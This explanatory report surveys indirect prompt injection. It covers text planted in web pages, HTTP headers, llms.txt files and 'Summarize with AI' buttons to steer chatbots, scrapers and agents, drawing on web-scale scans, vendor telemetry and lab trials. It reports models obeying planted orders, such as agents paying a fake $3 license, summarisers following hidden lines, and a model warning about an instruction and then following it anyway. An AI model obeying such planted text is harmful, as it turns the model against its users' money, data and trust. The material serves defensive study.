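# Text planted in public places to steer AI readers

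## How AI systems read public text and why planted text can steer them

Planted text is text that someone puts in a public place to change what an AI system does after reading it. The place may be a company's own web page, a wiki article, a bug report on an open-source project or the description of a software package. The AI reader may be a chatbot that searches the web before answering, a crawler that collects pages in bulk, or an agent, which is a system that takes actions such as running commands, filling in forms and paying for things, as well as writing answers. Some people who plant text want a more favorable product review, some want passwords, and many only want automated visitors to leave their pages alone.

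The idea entered the research literature in February 2023. Until then, "prompt injection", a term that dates from 2022, had mostly suggested a user typing mischievous requests into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could write instructions somewhere the chatbot would later look, without ever using the chatbot. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They argued that retrieval, which means fetching documents for a model to answer from, blurs the line between data and instructions.

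### One sequence of words

A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it. When someone asks a chatbot about a web page, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's question and the words of the page into one long text. The model then continues that text, with no separate channel for the page.

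Databases once had a similar weakness. In a SQL injection attack, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, because the model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. In his example, a candidate adds a hidden line to a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application, and the system receives that line in the same stream of text as the recruiter's criteria. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this weakness.

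Developers use special markers to show which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to give tool text the least authority. But the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a text's style can outweigh its label. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed. In one model, text that sounded like a user's request but carried the tool label scored 88% as user text and 9% as tool output. Across 1,000 laboratory attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success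 rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Training still helps. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that hardening Google's Gemini model has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures and says this is not a problem one "solves" and moves on from. Ye and colleagues offer a reason why training can help without solving the problem: a model may learn to refuse the attacks it saw in training but not learn to tell where a piece of text came from, so an unfamiliar attack gets through.

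### From web server to answer

Suppose a resident asks an assistant what the council charges for emptying a garden bin. The answer is on a page that lists the charges (£52 a year, £40 for a second bin) and the collection days (Tuesdays in the north of the district, Thursdays in the south).

The assistant's software first fetches the page. The web server returns source code, which mixes the words with instructions to a browser about layout. An extraction program then keeps the words and removes the code, because layout takes up room and seldom helps with the question. If a search has found many pages, the software also ranks them, or passages cut from them, and keeps the few that best fit the question (systems differ in whether they rank or extract first). A page that ranks too low never reaches the model, and Greshake and colleagues pointed out early on that attackers could use ordinary search-engine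 optimisation to raise their pages' ranking. The software adds the remaining text to the sequence beside the resident's question, and the model writes an answer. An agent might then fill in the subscription form.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a short-lived web page about bin collections, which Saxton invented with no real council behind it. He added six instructions for any AI assistant that read the page: write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell the user that the subscription was free. In September 2026 he asked the multi-agent system he runs at home about the bins. Text extraction happened to drop two of the instructions, but the other four reached the model as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days. A person looking at the page would not have known that most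 of the instructions were there.

Saxton asked by three routes: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. All three gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent. The demonstration used one page and three runs on his own equipment, so it can't be used to estimate how often such text succeeds. The result doesn't reassure Saxton, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". He relies instead on a program outside the model that blocks any part of the system from writing, sending or running things once that part has read a page.

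The extraction step also affects how likely a model is to obey planted instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing such instructions, with each page supplied in one of four formats. Smaller models given plain text followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Reducing a page to plain text removes some of the clues that a planted line was not part of the article.

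### Orders and false information

Saxton's assistants resisted every order on the page, but they also told him that a subscription cost £52, a price he had made up as background detail. If a resident had found the page and believed it, the harm would have come from the made-up prices.

A planter can steer an AI reader by giving it an order, which is indirect prompt injection, or by giving it false or slanted information that it repeats as if it were reliable. The two methods need different defences, though they can overlap, as when Saxton's page told the assistant to call the subscription free.

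A filter against orders looks for text that addresses the AI system or tries to change its task. Such text is hard to filter reliably. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. Some orders are also harmless. Saxton found a software vendor's documentation that told AI readers to fetch an index file first. A false statement such as "the subscription is free" is harder to catch, because it contains no order and looks the same as a true sentence about a cheaper council. A checker would need to know the real price or have some reason to doubt whoever published the page.

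*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, calls this semantic manipulation and describes it as working "without issuing overt commands". It can involve outright lies, but confident or emotional phrasing can also tilt a summary. The paper cites Germani and Spitale (2025), who found that models judged the same text differently when told that a different author had written it. It also cites Zou and colleagues (2025), who needed to add only a handful of carefully built documents to a large collection to reliably change a system's answers to questions they had chosen.

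Researchers have also built detectors for poisoned documents that examine statistical features of the text or the model's internal activity instead of looking for commands. An honest-looking article with one wrong price would probably contain few signs that these detectors could pick up.

### What a misled reader can do

How much harm follows depends a great deal on what the reader is able to do next.

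| AI reader | What it takes in | What can happen if planted text misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Pages that rank well for a question | A false answer, an unearned recommendation, a link to a scam |
| Summariser or email assistant | An open page, a document, incoming mail | A distorted summary; leaked messages if it can also send mail |
| Crawler or scraper | Pages in bulk | Corrupted data that other systems later use |
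| Screening system | CVs, manuscripts, reviews | The wrong candidate or paper goes forward |
| Customer-support agent | Customers' messages, help pages | Disclosed account data, unauthorised changes |
| Browsing agent | Whole sites, including reviews and comments | Purchases, messages or changed settings in the user's name |
| Coding agent | Code, documentation, bug reports, package descriptions | Commands run on the developer's machine, stolen keys, unsafe code |

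David C suggests judging a system by its worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. By that test, a chatbot whose only tool is search poses a modest risk to the person using it, although it may mislead many people at once.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested browsing agents in the laboratory on copies of six well-known services, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, with hostile text placed where ordinary users can write. The planted text diverted the agents in 25% of tasks on average across six models, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. A diverted agent also doesn't necessarily finish the attacker's task. In an earlier benchmark of web agents, cited by Franklin and colleagues, simple planted instructions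 partly took over the agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's full goal far less often.

### The six "agent traps"

*AI Agent Traps* is the most widely reported attempt to map the whole field. Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by the part of an agent's work they target. Content injection targets perception with text that software reads but people do not see. Semantic manipulation targets reasoning. Cognitive state traps target memory and learning by placing material in a stored knowledge base or the agent's own notes, where it takes effect later, perhaps for a different user. Behavioural control traps are explicit commands to act, for instance to send private files to an outsider. Systemic traps exploit the fact that many agents respond alike, so one fabricated financial report might trigger widespread automated selling. Human-in-the-loop traps use the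 agent against the person supervising it, for example by having it produce technical summaries that a tired reviewer approves without careful checking.

The paper is a classification, and its success rates come from earlier experiments that measured quite different things. The figure of 15–29% is from Verma and Yadav (2025), who put instructions into 280 web pages and counted how often a model's summary changed. For theft of private data, Shapira and colleagues (2025) had success rates above 80% against five web-using agents, using instructions disguised as help with the task, while Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) averaged around 20% with simpler instructions in simulated banking tasks. Because results vary this much for even one kind of harm, no single percentage can describe "agent traps" as a whole.

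The highest widely quoted range, 58–90%, comes from *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* by Triedman and colleagues (2025). They studied systems in which one program hands out work to several agents, and measured how often hostile content could make that program route work through agents the user never meant to involve. The rate varied with the coordinating program. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* applied the range to a slightly different scenario, in which a code repository tricks an agent into launching a poisoned helper. Franklin and colleagues cite the experiment only as early evidence for that scenario. The same article mentions agents that gave up credit card numbers in 10 out of 10 tries, a separate result from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Maryland.

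The Decoder also quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. The paper's account is more cautious and safer to rely on. It describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical, and one systemic variant, in which an attacker splits a command into harmless-looking fragments across several sources, as still mostly hypothetical.

### Who plants the text

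The six categories are not based on who planted the text, although that makes a large difference to what a site or an AI company can do about it. Khodayari and colleagues distinguish three kinds of planter and give each one's share of the about 12,000 planted instructions they found across 1.2 billion web addresses.

Site operators account for 80.6%. An operator controls everything the server sends, including parts that no visitor sees, and can copy one instruction onto every page with a single setting, which is how 179 hosts came to carry 9,731 instructions. The operator also moderates the site, so there is no separate moderator to complain to.

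Contributors supply material, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, for someone else's platform to publish. Their share is 17.6%, spread over 2,058 pages but only 25 hosts. Contributors must follow the platform's template and rules, but their text gains whatever standing the platform has with search engines and AI readers.

Passing commenters on forums, blogs and social media wrote the remaining 1.8% of the instructions, or 220 on 81 hosts. They have the least control, and a site can delete what they write. But a comment can appear beneath an honest article on a respectable site without the owner knowing, and text extraction may pass the article and comment to the model as a single text.

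These shares cover only text that gives commands to an AI system. The researchers searched for the typical wording of such commands, so the shares do not include a shop owner's lies about a product or a contributor's slanted article.

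## A count of instructions to AI on 1.2 billion web addresses

Saxton's bin-collection page showed that planted orders can reach a model, but not how many other pages carry them. Khodayari and colleagues set out to measure this on the public web, using text that other people had already planted. They also counted the pages without such text, so they can give a rate, unlike the security companies that have looked at the same problem.

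### From search phrases to confirmed instructions

Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages about once a month. They had enough computing power to process roughly half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is, roughly, one website's name). This took fifty parallel processes about four weeks.

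The team searched for phrases because running an AI classifier over every page would have cost too much. They collected known wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms, such as "commands" for "instructions", to make a list of 3,963 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages across 999 hosts.

Many of those matches were false alarms, because tutorials, code samples and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped matches that appeared in similar contexts and used a sample of 1,000 groups to identify common false alarms. They then opened representative pages in a browser and read the remaining unclear matches individually. They kept only matches that served as instructions to an AI system, not quotations or explanations. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

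So 57% of the matches were false alarms, and about seven in ten of the matching hosts had only false alarms. Google had the same problem in its own scan, which Brunner, Liu and Pande described in *AI threats in the wild* in April 2026. Most of their raw matches were educational material about prompt injection. A platform that deleted posts on a phrase match alone would mostly delete posts that discuss prompt injection.

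Khodayari and colleagues skipped this reading only for matches in HTTP headers, all of which they accepted. These headers contain technical information that a web server sends ahead of the page and that browsers don't display. The researchers reasoned that an order to disregard earlier instructions has no ordinary technical use there. That seems right, but it means that about half of their final collection was included without anyone checking the context.

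### Eight pages in a million

The Common Crawl figures work out to about one affected page in 124,000 and one affected host in 87,000.

The instructions are spread very unevenly across hosts. An affected host in Common Crawl has 42 of them on average, while the host with the most in the whole collection has 2,180. If one large site added or removed a line in its page template, the page rate would change noticeably but the host rate would barely change. The host rate is therefore the better guide to how many parties are planting text.

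Neither rate measures how often an AI reader comes across an instruction, because the archive counts each address once regardless of its traffic, and the affected sites tend to be obscure. Rates are lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rise sharply beyond the 100,000th, though some well-known job boards, web hosts, shopping sites and phone companies also have raised rates.

A crawler such as Common Crawl's can easily miss servers that no page links to, so the team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by numerical address. These searches added 3,312 confirmed instructions, for a total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

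These extra finds can't be used to estimate prevalence. The two services returned only pages that matched the researchers' phrases, so there is no count of non-matching pages to compare them with. The finds also change the mix of instructions substantially. An instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text forever appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Common Crawl supplied only 285 hosts in total, so at least 733 of the 1,018 came from Censys or Shodan. One operator, or one server setting that people copied from each other, could account for most of them.

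The true rates are higher than 8 and 11, by an unknown amount. The phrase list covered plain English wordings, so it would miss an instruction in another language, in disguised spelling or inside an image. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media. Google's team had the same gap in its data and set social media aside for a separate study.

A site can also show an instruction only to visitors that it takes for AI agents. Nobody has measured how common this is, but some sites already check whether a visitor is an AI bot. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a scan for the security company Signals Corps, found 139 sites whose servers attached a note recording whether they had classified the visitor as one. The visitor was always Common Crawl's crawler, which 136 of the sites had classified as an AI bot. Andrews doesn't claim that these sites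 served AI visitors different pages, but they could have. An archive built by a crawler that identifies itself would then hold the wrong version for counting such instructions.

### What the planters wanted

To work out the aims, two researchers grouped the 15,387 instructions by meaning and gave each group one or more labels.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request to the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
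| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Print random numbers or repeat a word endlessly |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this text or reuse these personal details |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise this product, cite this page, favor this candidate |
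| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or hand over keys |

The instruction counts add up to 20,249, well above the total, because one line can be counted under several aims. For example, a notice that forbids AI training and then tells the model to print nonsense can count under both data protection and disruption.

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which describes the wording better than the likely motive. Of the 8,894 cases, 8,469 only try to make the output useless. Site operators wrote most of the instructions, and an operator who puts nonsense orders on their own pages is probably trying to spoil the text for companies that scrape it. One example in the paper combines the most common order, to return random numbers, with a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The category also includes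 157 instructions to run commands, some of which would wipe files or delete database tables if an agent with the right access carried them out.

Most bot detection works by placing a line in a sign-up form, forum or job advertisement that tells any AI system to use a particular phrase. The owner then knows that a reply containing the phrase came from a machine. Employers use these lines to spot automated applications, and some applicants plant praise where employers' screening software will read it (48 instructions on 23 hosts). Another 598 instructions, on just 41 pages, are honeypots, which direct an agent to an address that exists only to record the visit.

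The reputation category is smaller than its commercial appeal might suggest. It includes 1,040 attempts to promote a product or some content and 502 to force a positive review. Another 542 tell the model to treat a page as the authority on its subject and cite it, and nearly all of these come from one host. Attempted theft is rarer still, with 13 cases. Nine are aimed at the developer's standing instructions and four at secrets such as passwords or keys. The low count may reflect where thieves look for victims more than how many thieves there are. Khodayari and colleagues point out that customer-support agents, the main target of such attempts, often have access to account data and internal systems, and many work behind logins that Common Crawl doesn't pass.

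Google's categories are close to those in the table above, which has no separate row for helpful guidance. They are pranks, helpful guidance, search optimisation, deterring AI agents and two malicious categories, theft and destruction. Google's example of helpful guidance is a site that allows AI summaries and tells the summariser to add relevant context. Its researchers consider this benign but note that the same technique could insert misinformation. One of the deterrents lures the scraper to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste its resources.

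Google judged nearly all of this text unsophisticated. The data-theft example it published was a site author's experiment, and it saw no significant use of the stronger data-stealing methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The orders to delete files also looked like pranks or experiments and seemed unlikely to work. Some of the more elaborate text came from people trying to improve their standing in AI search, including one passage that an automated marketing tool seems to have written.

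### The same few sentences

The wording varies much less than the aims. Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions that shared most of their words into 363 templates. Of these, 54 cover 95% of the instructions, and 144 appear only once. The order to return random numbers accounts for 3,504 instructions on 373 hosts, almost a quarter of the collection.

The researchers conclude that a defence aimed at the common templates would bring quick benefits, and it would certainly catch a lot of what is on the web now. They also report that 99% of the instructions are direct orders to the model to drop its task, and conclude that defenders should look for such orders first. But that figure is largely a result of their method. They built their phrase list mainly around such orders, so it would seldom have matched a page that steered a model by gentler means.

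Security companies have wondered whether the shared wording points to organised groups. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint took templates that recur on several domains as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", though neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues saw no evidence of coordination in their data either. The wording could also recur because the stock phrases are famous and easy to copy, or because ordinary website software can put the same text on many sites. For example, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* reports that a plugin had produced two thirds of the archive's 584,107 llms.txt files, which are a proposed standard place for sites to describe themselves to AI systems.

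### Text that people don't see

Khodayari and colleagues report that a human visitor would not see 87% of the instructions. Most of these, about 70% of the collection, are in places that browsers never display, such as headers, source code comments and data meant for search engines. The collection's other 4,608 instructions are in the body of a page, where text normally shows. The team loaded those pages in January 2026 and found 2,703 instructions hidden by the page's styling or layout and 236 in plain view. Another 1,583 had disappeared since the crawl, and 86 were on pages that would not load.

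The remaining 13% is therefore mostly text that nobody could check. Confirmed visible instructions make up only 1.5% of the collection. But the test for concealment was broad. Text counted as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines, so some of the text counted as hidden is only pale.

Text can also be invisible to people without anyone having meant to hide it, because a header is a normal place to put a message for software. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could serve as a warning sign. It probably could for text concealed in the body of a page, since honest authors have few reasons to conceal text there, but Andrews's scan shows that it is a much weaker sign for headers. She examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, and found 7,959 sites that sent a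 header written for AI systems. On 7,271 of those sites it was a pointer, usually to an llms.txt file, much like the vendor's documentation that Saxton came across. Only 30 sites, or 0.4%, tried to give the AI reader orders, and 22 of those were playing pranks.

Searching for AI-related header names would have been an inefficient way to find those 30. Andrews counted 283 header names aimed at AI systems, and a detector that relied on names alone would have flagged 910 unrelated sites.

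Andrews's 30 sites are far fewer than the roughly 1,640 hosts where Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in headers. Most of the difference comes from where they looked. Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts of any kind to the larger count, so at least 1,355 of the 1,640 came from Censys or Shodan, which Andrews did not use. She also read a tenth of a snapshot, while they read half of one. The two figures can't show whether the practice grew or shrank between October 2025 and September 2026.

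So far, the files written specially for AI systems contain very few planted instructions. Andrews's company also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and in October 2026 reported injection attempts in two of them. Common Crawl found "a few" among its 584,107. An agent may well treat such a file as the site's official guidance, so it might be more likely to follow an order planted there than one in a page comment.

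### Old instructions and new ones

To find out how long the instructions last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

About two thirds of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already had an instruction then, so planted text on the web is evidently not a series of brief experiments. But the table includes only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025. It leaves out any page whose owner added one in 2024 and removed it six months later, so typical lifetimes are probably shorter than these percentages suggest. The table can't show growth for the same reason. About a third of the pages acquired their instructions within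 the year, but nobody counted how many other pages lost theirs.

Measuring growth requires repeating the same scan over time, which Google did. It reports that the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That would be fast for three months, but Google gives no absolute count, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would produce the same figure as a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether the figure allows for the size of the archive, which it says varies between two and three billion pages. The malicious category was small and included many apparent experiments. The 32% rise is some evidence that more people are trying this, but very weak evidence about how much more harm they do.

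The web-data company Dataprovider describes a longer trend in an undated article, *Hidden prompts in HTML*. The number of hosts in its index containing one stock phrase was stable until June 2024, jumped that July and kept growing through 2025. The text again gives no totals beyond "dozens of active websites", but mentions a few that tell AI systems to send cryptocurrency to a given wallet. The article links the jump to the spread of AI browsers, which is hard to accept because the two it names, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, did not come out until 2025.

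### How often models obeyed

These scans found instructions on pages but didn't show whether the instructions work, and none of the scans traced an actual victim. To get some idea of the effect, Khodayari and colleagues ran their summarising trials on copies of the pages they had collected. They took 100 distinct instructions, with one page for each, and gave every page to all 13 models in all four formats. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted text.

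It had done so in 81 of the 5,200 trials, a compliance rate of 1.6%.

| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed commercial models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% | 3.9% |

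Small models were the most easily misled, but the large open models did slightly worse than the medium ones, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Age may also matter, since the large group included Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, while most of the medium models were recent. The closed group consisted of GPT-5.4 and one small model from ByteDance, and five compliances are too few to show whether this group differs from the medium one. Newer commercial models have come out since.

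The page's format affected compliance more than model size did. Across all 13 models, the compliance rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for the page's source code, 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the page as a browser would show it, and 0.2% for the complete server response with its headers. The highest rate for any combination of model size and format was 8%, or about 24 of 300 trials, for small models reading plain text.

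The researchers attribute this mainly to the clues that plain text loses, such as a tag marking a line as a comment or as hidden, but they warn that some of the apparent safety comes from models failing to give a usable answer at all. Source code and full responses are often longer than a model can take in at once, and the models gave no usable answer in 20.3% of source code trials and 25.8% of full response trials. These failures account for only a little of the gap. Without them, the rate for source code rises from 1.1% to about 1.4% and the rate for full responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. The snapshots reached their 1.1% with few failures.

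Another possible cause, which is harder to rule out, is that the four formats don't pass on the same material. For example, an instruction in a header appears only in the full server response, and a snapshot of the visible page may drop text that a visitor can't see. Some of the difference between formats may therefore arise because some instructions never reached the model. This doesn't weaken the practical point about plain text, which had the highest rate even though it leaves out the headers.

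In six of the more than 800 trials in which a model recognised the planted text, the model pointed it out and then followed the instruction anyway. In one case it switched to German, and in others it returned the requested output along with a warning about the page. This was rare, but it shows that a warning in an answer does not prove the rest of the answer is unaffected by the planted text.

The 1.6% compliance rate doesn't measure the chance that a planted instruction on the web succeeds, because the sample gave each distinct wording the same weight, whether it came from one page or from thousands. Each wording went through 52 trials, so a handful of effective ones could have produced most of the 81 compliances. Most of the instructions were also crude, and many of the lines that Khodayari and colleagues collected read more like a protest or a joke. Andrews quotes Anthropic's 2025 tests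 of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in which attacks that were meant to succeed did so 23.6% of the time without the company's protections and 11.2% with them.

The most important limit is that Khodayari and colleagues had the models summarise pages without any tools, so the worst a model could do was write a bad summary. The results can't show whether a model that accepted a planted instruction would go on to send an email or run a command. Real agents have safeguards that these models lacked, but they also have longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong, so the rate for agents could be higher or lower.

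Andrews did test agents on a very small scale. In October 2026 she placed test headers on a site and sent Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku to it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All three models noticed the headers during ordinary jobs, such as checking that the site was up, but none acted on them by default. When she changed the user's request to tell the agent to follow the site's directions, the agents obeyed the headers in 7 of 9 runs.

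## Web pages that tell AI what to recommend, approve or pay for

Most of the planted instructions found in the scans of the open web were jokes, protests or attempts to spoil scraped text, but some were meant to make money. One page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount had invented customer comments and 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the page in detail. The seller was targeting an AI checker that reviews advertisements and would normally reject a scam. The seller disguised some of the hidden text as new instructions for the checker and claimed that a compliance team had already cleared the ad. Unit 42 found the page in the company's monitoring data and first announced the find in December 2025. It knows of no earlier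 report of a real attempt of this kind.

This was a live scam aimed at real buyers, but there is no evidence that the hidden text worked. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past a deployed ad checker, and it names no platform that carried the ad. The 24 attempts disguised much the same message in different ways, so the seller needed only one to get past the filters. Labels in the page's code identified the method used in each attempt, which suggests that someone was working through a list of known tricks without knowing which, if any, would work.

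### What other pages asked for

Unit 42 also describes twelve other live cases and sorts planted instructions into four levels of severity.

| Severity | What the level covers | Live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nuisance output, blocking scrapers, wasting computing time | Print "cabbage" five million times; produce nonsense |
| Medium | Biased answers or decisions, with no direct financial gain | Rate a job candidate as extremely qualified; write only praise for a spa |
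| High | Fraud, scams and unauthorised payments | Approve the glasses ad; recommend a fake betting site; buy running shoes; take out a paid subscription; make a donation; send $5,000 |
| Critical | Damage to systems, or leaks of private data | Delete a database; wipe and crash a computer; hand over a company's contact details |

The levels depend on what would happen if an AI reader obeyed, not on how likely it is to obey. A bare order to delete "your database" therefore counts as critical, although Google's researchers thought similar orders in their own scan were probably pranks. So does a request for contact details, placed beside the copyright notice on a personal website and addressed to any AI system that works for a company. The ranking is useful for deciding which tools to give an agent, but it doesn't measure how dangerous these particular pages are.

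The betting site impersonated a well-known gambling brand, with plain text in its footer calling it the official site for India and the only one to trust. An assistant that repeated this would send its user to a phishing page. The $5,000 order included a payment link and instructions to send the money and confirm.

Unit 42 reports the share of each aim across its telemetry. Irrelevant output was the most common at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. Unit 42 gives no totals, and it isn't clear whether these are percentages of pages or of individual instructions. If they are percentages of instructions, the glasses page alone would count as much as 24 ordinary pages.

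Plain visible text was the most common placement, at 37.8%. Text in the attributes of the page's code made up 19.8% according to the article but 18.6% in its chart, and text hidden by the page's styling made up 16.9%. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm visibility for only 1.5% of the instructions they found, but their count included server headers, so the two figures for visible text aren't directly comparable.

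The effort put into the glasses page was also unusual. About three quarters of the pages in the telemetry had a single planted instruction, and 85.2% of the instructions relied on what Unit 42 calls social engineering, such as false claims of authority or urgency.

In April 2026 another security company, Forcepoint, published ten live cases in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani found them by searching the company's telemetry for stock phrases, and concludes that people are actively using such text as a weapon. Several of his examples support this only weakly. One hidden block forbids the AI to answer questions about the page and suggests that it write a poem about corn instead. Another tells the AI to credit the site's author and then output the word "cows". A third, which tries to trigger a refusal, is labelled "AI funnies" in the code. The page that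 asks for a secret API key (a password that one program uses with another) also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may belong to a puzzle.

The rest of the list includes an order to delete what looks like a backup folder, a request for a donation and the same $5,000 page that Unit 42 had reported. Sewani takes the exact amount and step-by-step directions as evidence that whoever planted the text meant an agent to make the payment at once. He may be right, but a prankster could just as easily have written an exact amount. He reports no victims or losses.

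Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection against such pages and advertise it in their reports, as does Zscaler, whose findings come next. Their commercial interest is a reason to be wary of words like "weaponized" when the evidence is a line of text on a website, but not to doubt that the pages exist, since anyone could have looked them up.

### A three-dollar license

The clearest attempt to take money from agents is in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which reports two campaigns that were live in mid-2026. The first used a website posing as documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that coding agents looking for help with an installation problem would find it. The operator also used hidden text and data meant for search engines to tell the agent that the error came from a missing license, which it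 could buy. The license cost $3.00 by card or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and the buyer received a fake key.

A payment this small might look like a routine cost of finishing the job. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media, the other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, among other things. One of these sites is the running-shoe page on Unit 42's list, so adding up the three companies' cases would count that page and the $5,000 page twice.

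To test whether the text could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This is a laboratory result for an agent without the spending limit that a careful developer would set, although Zscaler calls it "measurable real-world impact". It does show that text a scammer had actually put online could trick fairly recent commercial models.

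The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it, because human visitors saw the same payment options. Zscaler's report therefore doesn't link any losses to the campaign, but an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two campaigns caused financial losses.

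The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one and rank it first. Zscaler asked the same number of models which addresses they would trust. None accepted the fake when the real site was among the pages supplied. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent had only the fake page. These results are more encouraging for well-known services than for a shop or product that has no established page for comparison.

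### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember

Real businesses, as well as scammers, give orders to AI systems for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The attempts came from 31 real companies, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and law.

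The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favor the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button.

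Here, unlike in the other cases, the planted words reach the assistant as the user's own request, so training a model to distrust text from web pages wouldn't help. The user could read the full request before sending it or check the assistant's saved memories afterwards, but few people are likely to do either.

Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and traces its spread to free tools that add such buttons to a site. The tools' makers market them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft counted attempts but does not say how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported in its Copilot assistant. The article's stories of a ruined business and a misled parent are hypothetical.

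### Claims that contain no order

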